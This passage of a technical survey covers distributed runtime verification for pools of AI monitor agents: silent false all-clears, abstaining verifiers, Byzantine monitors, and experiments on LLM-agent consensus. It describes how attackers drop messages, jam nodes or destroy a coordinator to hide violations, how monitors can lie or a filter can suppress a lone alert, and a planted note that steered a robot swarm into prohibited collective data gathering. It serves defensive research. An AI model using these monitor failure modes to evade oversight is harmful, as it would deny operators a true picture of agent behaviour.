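Halpern and Zuck (1992), in *A little knowledge goes a long way*, analyse the problem in terms of knowledge. As Bickford, Constable and colleagues (2009), in *Knowledge-Based Synthesis of Distributed Systems Using Event Structures*, explain, no solution exists if the channel can corrupt messages undetectably or lose all of them. Halpern and Zuck therefore assume that the receiver can detect corruption, and that if a party keeps sending messages forever, the channel keeps delivering some of them. One of their solutions has two rules:

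- The sender sends the first item that it does not know the receiver to have.
- The receiver requests the first item that it does not have. The sender can infer from the request that all earlier items have arrived.

These rules leave open what each side stores, so a designer can replace each test of knowledge with a test of stored data that implies that knowledge. In Stenning's protocol, an early solution, each side keeps a counter and each message carries the item's number. The counters keep growing, but slowly, and need 20 bits after a million alerts.

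The alternating-bit protocol, published in 1969, replaces the counter with a single bit. The conference version of Halpern and Zuck's paper, *A little knowledge goes a long way* (1987), shows that both protocols are instances of one knowledge-based protocol. With two monitors, the alternating-bit protocol works as follows:

1. Monitor 1 sends the first alert marked 0 and repeats it until it receives an acknowledgement marked 0.
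2. Monitor 2 starts out expecting 0. When the alert arrives, it records the alert, sends an acknowledgement marked 0 and then expects 1.
3. If another copy marked 0 arrives, monitor 2 recognises it as a repeat and only acknowledges it again.
4. After receiving the acknowledgement, monitor 1 sends the second alert marked 1. The third is marked 0, and so on.

One bit is enough because the two monitors are never more than one alert apart, so monitor 2 only has to distinguish the next alert from a repeat of the last one. When the next alert arrives, monitor 2 can also infer that monitor 1 received its last acknowledgement.

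The protocol needs a channel that delivers messages in order. Suppose monitor 2 has recorded the second alert and is waiting for the third when a late copy of the first arrives, marked 0. The third alert is also marked 0, so monitor 2 records the old copy as the third alert and acknowledges it. Monitor 1 concludes that the third alert has arrived and stops sending it, so monitor 2 never receives it. With Stenning's numbers, monitor 2 would have recognised the old copy.

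Losing the bit is just as harmful. If monitor 2 restarts after the first alert and expects 0 again, it treats the second alert, marked 1, as a repeat. It acknowledges the alert without recording it, and monitor 1 moves on to the next alert. Bickford and colleagues require any stored test that replaces knowledge to be stable, meaning that once true, it stays true. A monitor whose record of received alerts can disappear violates this condition.

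The protocol economises only on bookkeeping. Monitor 2 must still store the alerts themselves, or act on each one before discarding it.

### Language models with truncated or summarised context

The depth model fits language models only loosely. It assumes that an agent draws every conclusion within its depth and none beyond it, but a language model could solve a familiar puzzle of depth 3 and miss an implication of depth 1 in a long log. In the depth model, an agent also never recovers the depth it uses on announcements, whereas a language model restarted with an empty context should be as capable as before. The bounds are more useful for calculating how much depth a protocol requires. An operator can then test whether the actual monitors can reason to that depth.

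A finite local state describes truncation well, where the oldest text drops out as new text arrives. Suppose a monitor's context window holds 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads) and its agents produce 50 tokens a second. An alert then stays in the window for about 33 minutes. If monitor 4's agents produce text twice as fast, it loses the alert after about 17 minutes, so the whole pool can rely on the alert for only that long. The operator can avoid this by reserving part of the window for open alerts, but that space can fill up, and a model may overlook text still in its window.

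Summaries are harder to predict. A monitor that replaces its log with a summary still knows about the theft only if every log that could have produced that summary includes the theft. The sentence "reviewed three security events, no further action" fails this test if the monitor might also have written it after three harmless logins. A summary can also mention an alert that never occurred. The monitor then has a false belief, which the logics of knowledge above do not represent.

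*Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Pitoni, 2019) more closely models a monitor that rewrites its notes. It separates working memory, which holds beliefs that may be false, from background knowledge, which holds general rules. Each belief has a time interval. In one example, an agent believes that somebody is married from time 6 onwards. When the person divorces at time 8, the agent shortens the belief to "married from 6 to 8" instead of deleting it, and adds "divorced from 9 onwards".

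A monitor could treat a revoked credential in the same way, by recording "stolen credential in use from 03:00 to 03:20" instead of deleting the alert. But the logic has no operator for common knowledge, and its agents revise beliefs only by applying their rules correctly, whereas a language model may drop the interval or the whole entry when it writes a summary.

Sequence numbers, acknowledgement bits and alert times are therefore safer stored in an ordinary program outside the model. The program can record them exactly and copy open alerts back into the context each time the model starts a new summary.

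## Proofs and tests of monitors that may be missing evidence

Numbering messages also lets a recipient notice that one is missing. This matters most when no monitor sees enough to detect a danger alone. Suppose the pool may export at most 1,000 customer records a night, and one night the agents under each of five monitors export 250. Each monitor sees only 250 of the 1,250 records exported.

Runtime verification checks a running system against an exact rule, using the events the system produces. In distributed runtime verification, the events come from several places or several monitors share the work. In the simplest design, every monitor sends its events to a central program, the verifier, which adds them up. If monitor 3's report gets lost, the verifier counts exactly 1,000 records and finds nothing wrong. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*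 (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) noted that most research on distributed runtime verification assumed that no machine crashes and no message gets lost, corrupted, duplicated or reordered.

### False all-clears

In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that messages arrive. In their model, several nodes, which would be the five monitors in the pool, send events to one verifier. An attacker can delay, reorder or drop messages and can cut a node off completely. The nodes are honest and the attacker cannot forge or change events, so every event the verifier receives really happened.

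The proofs cover rules for which a finite set of events can prove a violation and no later event can undo it. The export limit is such a rule, and the five reports of 250 records together prove that it was violated. Other examples are a limit on how many nodes may do something within an hour and a ban on taking certain steps in a certain order.

For these rules, the events that arrive can prove a violation even if others are missing, but they can prove compliance only if nothing relevant is missing. Each verdict therefore has two parts. The first is "violation", "no violation" or "unknown", which is an abstention. The second rates the evidence as intact, degraded (its order is in doubt), incomplete (events are missing) or unavailable (a node has gone silent). The overall rating is the worst rating of any node. If it is below intact, the verifier must change "no violation" to "unknown".

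A silent false all-clear is a report of "no violation, evidence complete" when a violation has occurred. Kekatos and colleagues consider this worse than an ordinary missed detection because the recipient cannot tell it from a correct report.

### Why a verifier with a deadline must be able to abstain

An operator would like the verifier to have three properties:

- Sound: it never gives a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation that did not happen.
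- Decisive: it never answers "unknown".
- Available: it always answers by the deadline.

Kekatos and colleagues prove that no verifier can have all three if the evidence has to come from at least two nodes. Their proof compares two runs, which for the export limit could look like this:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors 1, 2, 4 and 5 | Each reports 250 records | Each reports 250 records |
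| Monitor 3 | Reports 250 records, but the network drops the report | Has nothing to report |
| Records exported | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| Correct verdict | Violation | No violation |

1. The verifier has the same four reports in both runs and nothing from monitor 3. Messages can take arbitrarily long, so silence until the deadline does not tell it which run it is in.
2. An available verifier must answer by the deadline, and a decisive one must choose between "violation" and "no violation". Since its local state is the same, it gives the same answer in both runs.
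3. "No violation" is a silent false all-clear in run A, and "violation" is a false alarm in run B. The verifier is therefore not sound.

Guessing at random doesn't help much, because in one of the two runs the guess would be wrong at least half the time.

Like the coordinated attack proof, this proof relies on runs that a participant cannot tell apart. But here only one program decides, so it doesn't have to reach agreement with others, and the result does not follow from the impossibility of asynchronous consensus.

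The proof does not apply if one node sees all the relevant events, if every message arrives within a known time, or if the verifier has no deadline, in which case it may wait forever. Most operators of AI agents will want an answer in time to act on it, so they need a verifier that can abstain and a rule for what happens when it does, such as a default pause.

Kekatos and colleagues also require the verifier to give the correct verdict within a limited time whenever no event is missing, because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound and available but useless.

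### Checking that the evidence is complete

If each node numbers its events, a gap in the numbers proves that an event has not arrived. When event 8 from monitor 3 arrives before event 7, the verifier knows that event 7 exists, although it may only be late. If events arrive in order, the verifier needs to store only one number per node to detect gaps. This method cannot detect the loss of a node's most recent event, because no higher number has arrived.

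Each node therefore also sends a short summary at regular intervals, containing the highest number it has used and the current time. From a summary such as "7 events up to 03:08", the monitor can tell that event 7 was lost even if no event follows it. The summary also shows that the node is still connected. Kekatos and colleagues prove that one summary per node per interval is enough, however many events there are. At least one message per interval is also necessary, because the monitor can't tell whether a node that sends nothing is idle or disconnected.

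To notice missing summaries, the verifier needs its own clock. If it measured time by the messages it received, an attacker who silenced every node would also stop the clock. The verifier also needs a timeout, which is how long it waits before treating a node as silent, and no timeout is right in every case. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) tested three timeouts in 300 simulated missions of a robot swarm with irregular delays. A 2-second timeout caused about 2.9 false reports of silence per mission, and a 5-second timeout caused about 0.5. A 10-second timeout caused none, but the verifier took about 9 seconds to detect a jammed robot, compared with about 4 seconds with the 5-second timeout.

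Until the timeout expires, a node that an attacker has just cut off looks normal, so a verdict about the present moment could be a silent false all-clear. The protocol avoids this by dating each verdict to the latest time for which the verifier has complete evidence from every node. At 03:10, for example, it might hold the following:

| Monitor | Summaries received | Events received | Evidence complete up to |
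|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 events up to 03:10 | 1 to 12 | 03:10 |
| 2 | 9 events up to 03:10 | 1 to 9 | 03:10 |
| 3 | 7 events up to 03:08 | 1 to 7 | 03:08 |
| 4 | 14 events up to 03:09, 15 up to 03:10 | 1 to 14 | 03:09 |
| 5 | 4 events up to 03:10 | 1 to 4 | 03:10 |

The verifier can report that no violation occurred up to 03:08. If monitor 3 stays silent, this verdict remains true but becomes less useful over time. In normal operation, verdicts lag by at most the interval between summaries plus the longest delivery time.

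None of this requires common knowledge, because the verifier decides alone. But if the five monitors then have to respond to its verdict together, the earlier problems return.

### Members that leave

Some rules depend on who belongs to the pool. Suppose somebody must check every agent's log once an hour, and monitor 3 is responsible for a fifth of the agents. In one run, the operator shuts monitor 3 down and nobody takes over, which violates the rule. In another, monitor 3 checks the logs, but an attacker cuts it off before it can report. The verifier receives nothing from monitor 3 in either run. Even a perfect test of whether the verifier can reach monitor 3 wouldn't distinguish the two runs, because it can't reach monitor 3 in either.

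Kekatos and colleagues therefore have members announce arrivals and departures through the same numbered messages as other events. In their test, four simulated robots each had to observe one sector, and in each mission one robot either left or lost its connection. The table shows the number of time steps over six missions for each way of treating a silent robot.

| The verifier | Silent false all-clears | "Unknown" although the departure had settled the answer | Correct verdicts |
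|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed that the robot had left | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumed that it was still a member | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Relied on departure messages | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Operators may start and stop AI agents many times a day, so a verifier with an outdated list of members could often make one of these mistakes. When a monitor crashes, it cannot announce its departure, and the verifier still has to answer "unknown."

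### Losing a coordinator

In a larger system, nodes may send their events to a coordinator, which forwards them to the verifier. If the coordinator numbers the events, destroying it can hide the loss of some of them. Suppose an attacker destroys the coordinator after it has received events 1 to 10 but forwarded only 1 to 6. Its replacement starts a new sequence, so the verifier finds no gap in the numbering and may never detect that events 7 to 10 are missing.

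If the nodes number their own events, the verifier detects the loss when the affected node next reports. Kekatos and colleagues say an earlier version of their theory treated this as sufficient, but they found by measurement that silent false all-clears could still occur before that report, and that only dated verdicts prevented them.

The verifier can recover the lost events only if each node keeps its copy of an event until the verifier itself has acknowledged it. In the earlier retransmission protocol, a recipient stores an alert before acknowledging it. That is not enough here, because the coordinator's storage is destroyed along with the coordinator.

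Kekatos and colleagues simulated the destruction of a coordinator at six different times for each design:

| Who numbers events | Verdict applies to | Nodes keep events until acknowledged by | Runs with a silent false all-clear | Time steps before the loss shows | Runs in which the verdict was finally settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Present moment | Coordinator | 6 of 6 | 22 | 0 of 6 |
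| Coordinator | Present moment | Verifier | 6 of 6 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Node | Present moment | Coordinator | 6 of 6 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Node | Present moment | Verifier | 6 of 6 | 7 | 6 of 6 |
| Node | Last fully covered time | Coordinator | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Node | Last fully covered time | Verifier | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

In the 22-step case, the loss stayed hidden for the rest of the mission. The dated verdicts lagged by 4.3 time steps on average.

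They then repeated the test on three of the designs using real messaging software, killing the coordinator's process. Dated verdicts again produced no silent false all-clears, while the other designs produced them in four to six out of six runs.

### Results from the robot swarm

The main test used a simulated swarm of three aircraft and one ground vehicle, with language models planning their actions. An attacker planted a note telling the robots to divide the work of collecting information about a protected facility and to send the parts separately. Each robot's actions were permitted on their own, but together the robots assembled a prohibited set of information and exceeded a shared limit on radio emissions. One robot also entered a restricted zone without prior authorisation.

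The researchers tested these three incidents without any fault, with one lost report and with one jammed robot, which gives nine incidents in total.

| Design | No fault | One report lost | One robot jammed | Silent false all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot checks only itself | 0 detected | 0 detected | 0 detected | 9 |
| Central verifier that ignores missing evidence | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
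| Full protocol | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The full protocol detected six of the nine incidents, no more than the simple central verifier did, but unlike the verifier it answered "unknown" for the other three. The nine failures of the local checks were inevitable, because the researchers recorded an all-clear whenever every robot reported that it had followed its own rules.

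Removing one safeguard at a time showed that gap detection and the verifier's clock catch different failures. The lost report led to one silent false all-clear when gap detection was removed, and the jammed robot led to two when the clock was removed. Neither removal led to any in the other case.

The protocol achieved this without raising false alarms. In their earlier paper, Kekatos and colleagues report none in seven harmless scenarios that resembled the attacks, such as a mission in which the robots collected only three of the four parts. In 500 randomised missions with a lost report, the protocol never gave a false all-clear, while the simple verifier always did. They caution that such results test whether the design works as intended and do not measure accuracy in real operations.

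### The cost of summaries

Kekatos and colleagues also varied what the nodes sent. The verifier gave dated verdicts throughout.

| Each node sends | Bytes per node per window | Silent false all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events and summaries | 364 | 0 of 69 time steps | 26 of 69 |
| Every second event and summaries | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Summaries only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
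| All events, no summaries | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

The summaries take up 24 of 364 bytes, or less than 7%, and dropping them led to 25 silent false all-clears. Only a summary could reveal either fault in this test. The lost event was the node's last, so it left no gap, and without summaries no signal was expected from the jammed robot, so its silence could not be noticed. The rate of 25 in 72 therefore does not estimate how often such errors would occur in practice.

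When every second event was left out, the verifier never received all the events it needed to prove the violation, so it always returned "unknown". An operator who forwards only a sample of log entries to cut costs could get the same result for rules whose violations take several specific events to prove.

The traffic from the summaries doesn't grow with the number of events. At 16 events per window, they made up less than 2% of all traffic. Over real messaging software, the median verdict took 3.7 milliseconds, rising to 42 milliseconds when the link dropped 10% of messages.

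The swarm had only four simulated robots. The experiments on membership, coordinators and summaries ran the actual monitoring code, but with simulated timing and assumed message sizes. The researchers determined the correct verdicts by running the same code on the complete set of events, so the experiments would not have revealed an error in the code for a rule.

Language models planned the robots' actions, but ordinary programs monitored them by checking exact rules, such as whether a sum exceeded a limit. A language model that judges whether an agent's behaviour looks suspicious can be wrong even with complete evidence, and numbering the messages would not reveal the mistake.

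### Monitors that lie

The protocol also relies on honest nodes. If monitor 3 reports 50 exported records instead of 250, its message numbers are still correct and the evidence appears complete. The earlier paper by Kekatos and colleagues tests this problem on a small scale. The robots in the test reported emitting 800 bytes in total, below the limit of 900, but an independent radio sensor measured 1,200 and exposed the violation. When the attacker jammed the sensor, the verifier returned "unknown".

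Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, calculate how much independent observation is needed. In their model, messages always arrive but may be late, and up to t monitors may fail. Honest monitors can reconstruct the complete set of events only if enough of them saw each event:

| Type of failure | Monitors that must see each event | Matching verdicts needed |
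|---|---|---|
| Crashes | t + 1 | 1 |
| Lies | 2t + 1 | t + 1 |

With at most one faulty monitor (t = 1), two observers per event are enough if monitors can only crash, because at least one observer survives. Two are too few if the faulty monitor can lie. Suppose only monitors 1 and 2 should have seen an export, and only monitor 1 reports it. Monitor 1 may have invented the export, or monitor 2 may be hiding it. If three monitors see each export, at least two honest ones report it, while an invented export has only one report. The monitors can therefore accept every event that at least two of them report.

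Monitors also need a rule for when to stop waiting for reports. A monitor can reject an event once the reports it has received and those that could still arrive total fewer than two.

Each of the five monitors in the pool watches different agents, so the pool cannot tolerate a single crash under this model. To tolerate one liar, the operator would have to assign three monitors to every agent, which triples the work. To tolerate two, all five would have to watch every agent. Five monitors solving consensus without signatures could tolerate only one liar, but here the monitors start with overlapping evidence and do not have to solve consensus.

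The results apply to rules such as "all members chose the same leader", where an unreported event could always reveal a violation. A monitor can prove a violation from two conflicting choices, but it needs the complete record to rule one out.

### How many different opinions monitors need

The verifier has a third possible answer, "unknown", because evidence may be missing. Monitors that check a rule without a central verifier may also need more than two answers, but for a different reason. In Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers (2014), *On the Number of Opinions Needed for Fault-Tolerant Run-Time Monitoring*, each monitor writes what it has observed to a shared memory, reads what others have written and gives one opinion. It cannot wait for the others, because any of them may have crashed. The number of monitors that gave each opinion must then be enough to determine whether the rule holds.

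One of their examples is the choice of a leader. Each monitor names a leader, and the rule holds if they all name the same monitor and that monitor has taken part. Three opinions are enough:

| What a monitor reads | Its opinion |
|---|---|
| Everyone names the same leader, who has taken part | Green |
| Everyone names the same leader, who has not yet taken part | Orange |
| At least two different names | Red |

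The rule holds if at least one opinion is green and none is red. Suppose monitor 1 names monitor 2 and gives the opinion orange before any other monitor has written. Monitor 2 then names itself and gives green. If monitor 3 now names itself, it gives red. With each new monitor, the correct answer changes from "violated" to "satisfied" and back to "violated". Monitors cannot take back their opinions, so green has to override orange and red has to override both. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that two possible opinions are not enough for this rule.

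The length of the longest such sequence is the rule's alternation number, which is three here. For every k up to the number of monitors, k + 1 opinions are enough for any rule with alternation number k, and some of these rules need at least k. Five monitors may therefore need six different opinions for some rules.

Two opinions are enough for the export limit in this model. Further reports can only raise the total, so the answer changes at most once. The last monitor to write can read all the reports, and it answers "violation" if the total is above 1,000. The verifier in Kekatos and colleagues' work needs a third answer for the same rule because an attacker can keep reports from reaching it, whereas nothing written to the shared memory gets lost.

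Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues, in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification*, extend the result to rules about sequences of events. They show that four opinions ("satisfied", "violated", "probably satisfied" and "probably violated") can be too few, even for two monitors that check whether two requests have each received a reply. If the answer can change k times, 2⌈k/2⌉ + 4 opinions are always enough, which is eight for k = 3.

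### Rules about the order of events

The models of Fraigniaud and Bonakdarpour assume that the system stands still while the monitors examine it. In *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025) let the system keep running. They prove that monitors without timing information can then check only rules that do not depend on the real-time order of events at different places, however many different opinions the monitors may give.

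Suppose agent B may publish a report only after agent A has approved it. Monitor 1 watches agent A and monitor 2 watches agent B. If approval and publication happen in quick succession, with no message between the monitors in the meantime, swapping the two events changes neither monitor's local state. The monitors would therefore output the same opinions whether or not agent B broke the rule.

Castañeda and Rodríguez show that monitors can check many such rules indirectly if the system timestamps its responses. The monitors may then report an error in a correct run, but only if they can prove that the system can produce an incorrect one.

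The robot protocol also uses timestamps to check whether authorisation came before entry to the restricted zone. In the tests by Kekatos and colleagues, the rule checked for an authorisation within the previous five seconds, and the verdict became "unknown" when one robot's clock was wrong by ten seconds or more. An operator can avoid relying on clocks by having agent A issue a secret code with each approval and making that code necessary for agent B to publish. Agent B's use of the code then shows that the approval came first.

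## Experiments on whether language-model agents can agree

The proofs so far show what monitors could achieve with a suitable protocol, but not whether language models will find or follow one when they have only a prompt and each other's messages. Researchers have tested this by asking groups of language-model agents to agree on something simple, usually over channels that never lose a message.

### Agreement when every message arrives

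In *AGENTSNET*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) placed agents in networks of 4, 8 or 16, where each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours. In one of five tasks, every agent had to choose 0 or 1, and the group succeeded if all chose the same number. All agents were honest, and they exchanged messages in synchronised rounds, with enough rounds for information to cross the network. Of the ten models tested on 27 networks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, Claude 3.5 Haiku in 69% and Llama 4 Scout in 67%.

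This task is easier than it seems because any common number counted, so agents that all happened to favour 1 would have succeeded without communicating. A shared preference does not help agents elect exactly one leader, and success on that task ranged from 19% to 100%. In another task, the agents had to choose coordinators so that every link had a coordinator on at least one end and no coordinator was unnecessary. This resembles deciding which agents should act as monitors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 73% of runs, and no other model exceeded 50%.

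Larger groups did much worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents agreed on a common number in 85% of runs on the small networks, but with 100 agents their success rate fell to nearly zero on all five tasks. The transcripts show that some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other groups, agents followed a strategy they never mentioned to their neighbours. An operator could avoid both problems by giving the agents a strategy in advance.

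Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, set a harder task. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent broadcast a number and a short reason, read the others', and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

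The researchers ran 600 games without Byzantine agents, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

| Games | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention them | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4 (both models) | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 (both models) | 33.3% |

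Common knowledge of the proposals was not enough for the agents to agree. After the first round, every agent had seen every proposal and knew that the others had too. An ordinary program could then have finished at once with a rule such as "take the lowest starting number". The agents had no such rule, so each had to guess which number the others would choose.

### Stalls and wrong agreement

A group can fail by reaching the deadline without a decision (a stall) or by stopping with a wrong result. In the game of Berdoz and colleagues, a result is wrong if the honest agents stop while holding different numbers, or share a number that none of them started with. For monitors, a stall is usually less dangerous than a wrong result, which may go unnoticed. Everyone can see that a stalled group has made no decision, and a default pause can take over.

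Berdoz and colleagues added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games for each number of Byzantine agents. Even one made valid agreement much less likely. The groups stalled far more often than they stopped with a wrong result, which was rare.

The voting rule partly explains this. Stopping required two thirds of all votes, including those of the Byzantine agents, which were told in their prompt that voting to continue was usually best. With four Byzantine agents and eight honest ones, eight votes were needed to stop. If every Byzantine agent voted to continue, one hesitant honest agent could stall the group. A lower threshold would probably have produced fewer stalls but more wrong results. The Byzantine agents also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not send conflicting messages to different agents, the tactic that makes Byzantine agents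 hardest for classical protocols to handle.

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested newer and stronger models, three from the GPT-5.6 family and three from the Claude 5.5 family. In the first task, four agents, each holding one private fact, estimated how many workers a company needed in each of three roles. In the second, six agents also had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds, and the median of their final estimates became the group's decision.

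Gao counted a decision as accurate if it was within one worker of the correct answer for every role. The group agreed if its members' estimates differed by at most one worker for every role. Each row of the table shows how many of 240 runs had each result.

| Task | What agents shared | Accurate and agreed | Accurate, did not agree | Agreed, inaccurate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts | Estimates and explanations | 220 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
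| Combining facts | Estimates only | 8 | 0 | 13 | 219 |
| Reconciling facts | Estimates and explanations | 92 | 72 | 8 | 68 |
| Reconciling facts | Estimates only | 1 | 1 | 37 | 201 |

These groups could not stall, because the median always produced a decision. Agents rarely agreed on a wrong answer when they explained their estimates, but they did so in 37 of 240 runs when they had to reconcile facts from numbers alone. Monitors that exchange only the verdicts "move" and "stay" could agree on the wrong response in the same way, so an alert should include its evidence.

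The models also differed on the second task. With explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced accurate agreement in all 40 runs, while the three GPT-5.6 models together did so in only 10 of 120. Gao told the agents that the median would decide but never asked them to agree, so a low score does not show that a model was unable to agree. The runs also reused the same eight versions of each task, so the totals are less informative than their size suggests.

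Agents can also abandon a good decision. In the second task with explanations, 193 groups had an accurate median at some point. Of these, 37 lost it at least once, although some recovered it. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts this behaviour with Paxos, in which a value is permanent once a majority has accepted it. Language-model agents often change their answers after reading one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. If monitors vote on a response, an ordinary program should record the votes and make the decision final as soon as there is a quorum.

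### Adding a classical filter

In classical theory, agreement is possible if fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether language-model agents reach it in practice. They used 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small open model, and a growing number of Byzantine ones. In each round, every agent broadcast a proposed value between 0 and 50, having seen only the proposals from the previous round. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same value after a fixed number of rounds.

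In theory, 15 honest agents can reach agreement with up to seven Byzantine agents present, since 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. In 30 runs for each number of Byzantine agents, the groups often failed well below this limit. These failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists but not that prompted models will follow it.

Anand and Pappas then placed a classical filter between the messages and the model:

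1. A program collects the numbers that the agent has received and sorts them.
2. It removes the f lowest and the f highest, where f is the largest number of Byzantine agents that the designer expects.
3. The model sees only the remaining numbers and proposes its next one.

If an agent receives 3, 20, 21, 23 and 48 and f is 1, the model sees 20, 21 and 23. The filter raised the success rate to about 100%. It also worked when the designer overestimated the number of Byzantine agents, as in this test with f = 6 and ten runs per figure:

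| Byzantine agents | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The success rates without the filter are rough estimates. With two Byzantine agents, other batches of ten runs gave anything from 0% to 80%, depending on the temperature (how random the model's output is), the number of rounds and chance. The filter's advantage is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but this attack was easy for it to counter, because the Byzantine agents proposed numbers near 0 or 50, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker could evade the filter by staying within the honest agents' range. On another network, where agents heard from only some of the others, groups did well without the filter even with up to four Byzantine agents, and adding it helped little.

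The scoring records only whether the honest agents held the same number at the end, so it does not distinguish stalls from wrong results. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies filters from the same family to groups of language models and adds a confidence measure that each recipient computes for itself.

A filter like this could help monitors choose a common time to move to the backup, but it could also suppress the alert itself. Suppose each of five monitors reports 1 if it has detected a theft and 0 otherwise, and only monitor 1 has seen the stolen credential. With f = 1, the program removes the only 1 and one of the four 0s, leaving no report of the theft. As with monitors that lie, a program can safely discard a lone report only if several monitors watch the same agents.

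### When reports do not match decisions

In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied false reports in a stag hunt, a game in which a joint action earns a high reward only if enough players take part. In their main version, five agents each choose Stag or Hare. Stag earns 4 points if at least three agents choose it and nothing otherwise, while Hare always earns 2.

The agents spoke in turn, and each could read all earlier reports on a public transcript. For some agents, a program reversed the model's choice, carried out the reversed choice, and entered it in the transcript with an invented reason. The other agents did not know that this could happen. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model that played for up to four rounds. One of their analyses covers 2,852 decisions by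 agents whose choices the program did not reverse.

| Agents whose choices the program reversed | Rounds in which at least three agents originally chose Stag | Rounds in which at least three Stag choices took effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 78% | 12% |

Most of the collapse in the last column comes directly from the program reversing the agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the program reverses three of those choices, only two remain and the hunt fails, even though no agent became more cautious. The agents also responded to what they read. A transcript with only Stag reports was associated with a 50-point higher chance of choosing Stag than a transcript with none. But the program always changed the report and the action together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a false report. It also had no groups of five without reversals for comparison.

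An operator investigating a failed move should therefore compare what each monitor decided with what the system did. If all five monitors chose to move but a faulty tool left two fifths of the agents behind, better reasoning by the monitors would not have helped.

### Being told that messages are hidden

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a stricter stag hunt to study agents that see only some messages. The four players got 10 points each if they all chose Stag. If anyone chose Hare, those who chose Stag got nothing, while a player who chose Hare always got 3. Before choosing, each player broadcast one word. The researchers ran 20 games of five rounds for each condition, with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 as the four players. They repeated this with two other groups of models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of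 720 games.

In some games, each player saw only the words of their two neighbours. In others, one central player saw everyone's words, and the rest saw only the central player's. The table shows how often all four players chose Stag.

| Words that players could see | Players told what they could see | Players not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' | 5% | 100% |
| The central player's (who saw everyone's) | 0% | 80% |

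Within each row, the same words reached the same players, so delivery cannot explain the difference. A player gains by choosing Stag if it believes there is at least a 30% chance that all three others will too. A player who sees only two neighbours' words is missing just one word. But a player that knows this may be unsure what the unseen player will do, and whether its neighbours have similar doubts about another player. The researchers suggest that such reasoning caused the collapse. In the terms used earlier, the players may no longer have had common p-belief at p = 0.3 that everyone would cooperate.

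The experiment does not prove this, because the two prompts differed in other ways. Players in the first group also read the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" and an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said. Players in the second group were not told how many players there were, and the program also hid the past actions of players whose words they could not see. These differences probably matter, because the success rates in the first row were 70% and 100% even though nobody's words were hidden in either condition.

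Two other experiments had similar results. Berdoz and colleagues found less agreement when the prompt warned of Byzantine agents but there were none. In Gao's experiment, one agent left during the exchange, but the others could still see its explanations. Groups reached accurate agreement in 41 of 48 runs when nobody announced the departure and in 32 of 48 when somebody did. Gao ran each combination only once, so this result is weak evidence by itself.

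If this pattern holds for monitors, even an alert that reaches all five may not get them to act together, because each may doubt that the others will act. Hiding the channel's faults from the monitors might make them more willing to act, but it would not make a joint move safer. The uninformed players succeeded because all four were willing to cooperate. If the unseen player had meant to choose Hare, its neighbours would have had no warning. An operator can instead tell the monitors that alerts may get lost and give them a fixed rule for an unconfirmed alert, so they don't have to guess what the others will do.

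The models also reacted differently to a player that always said "stag" and then chose Hare. The other players chose Stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to Hare for the rest of the game. Qwen and Llama often kept choosing Stag, although it could no longer succeed, and earned far less. A pool of different models could therefore split after one failed joint move, even if every monitor saw the same failure.

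### Lost messages and safety alerts

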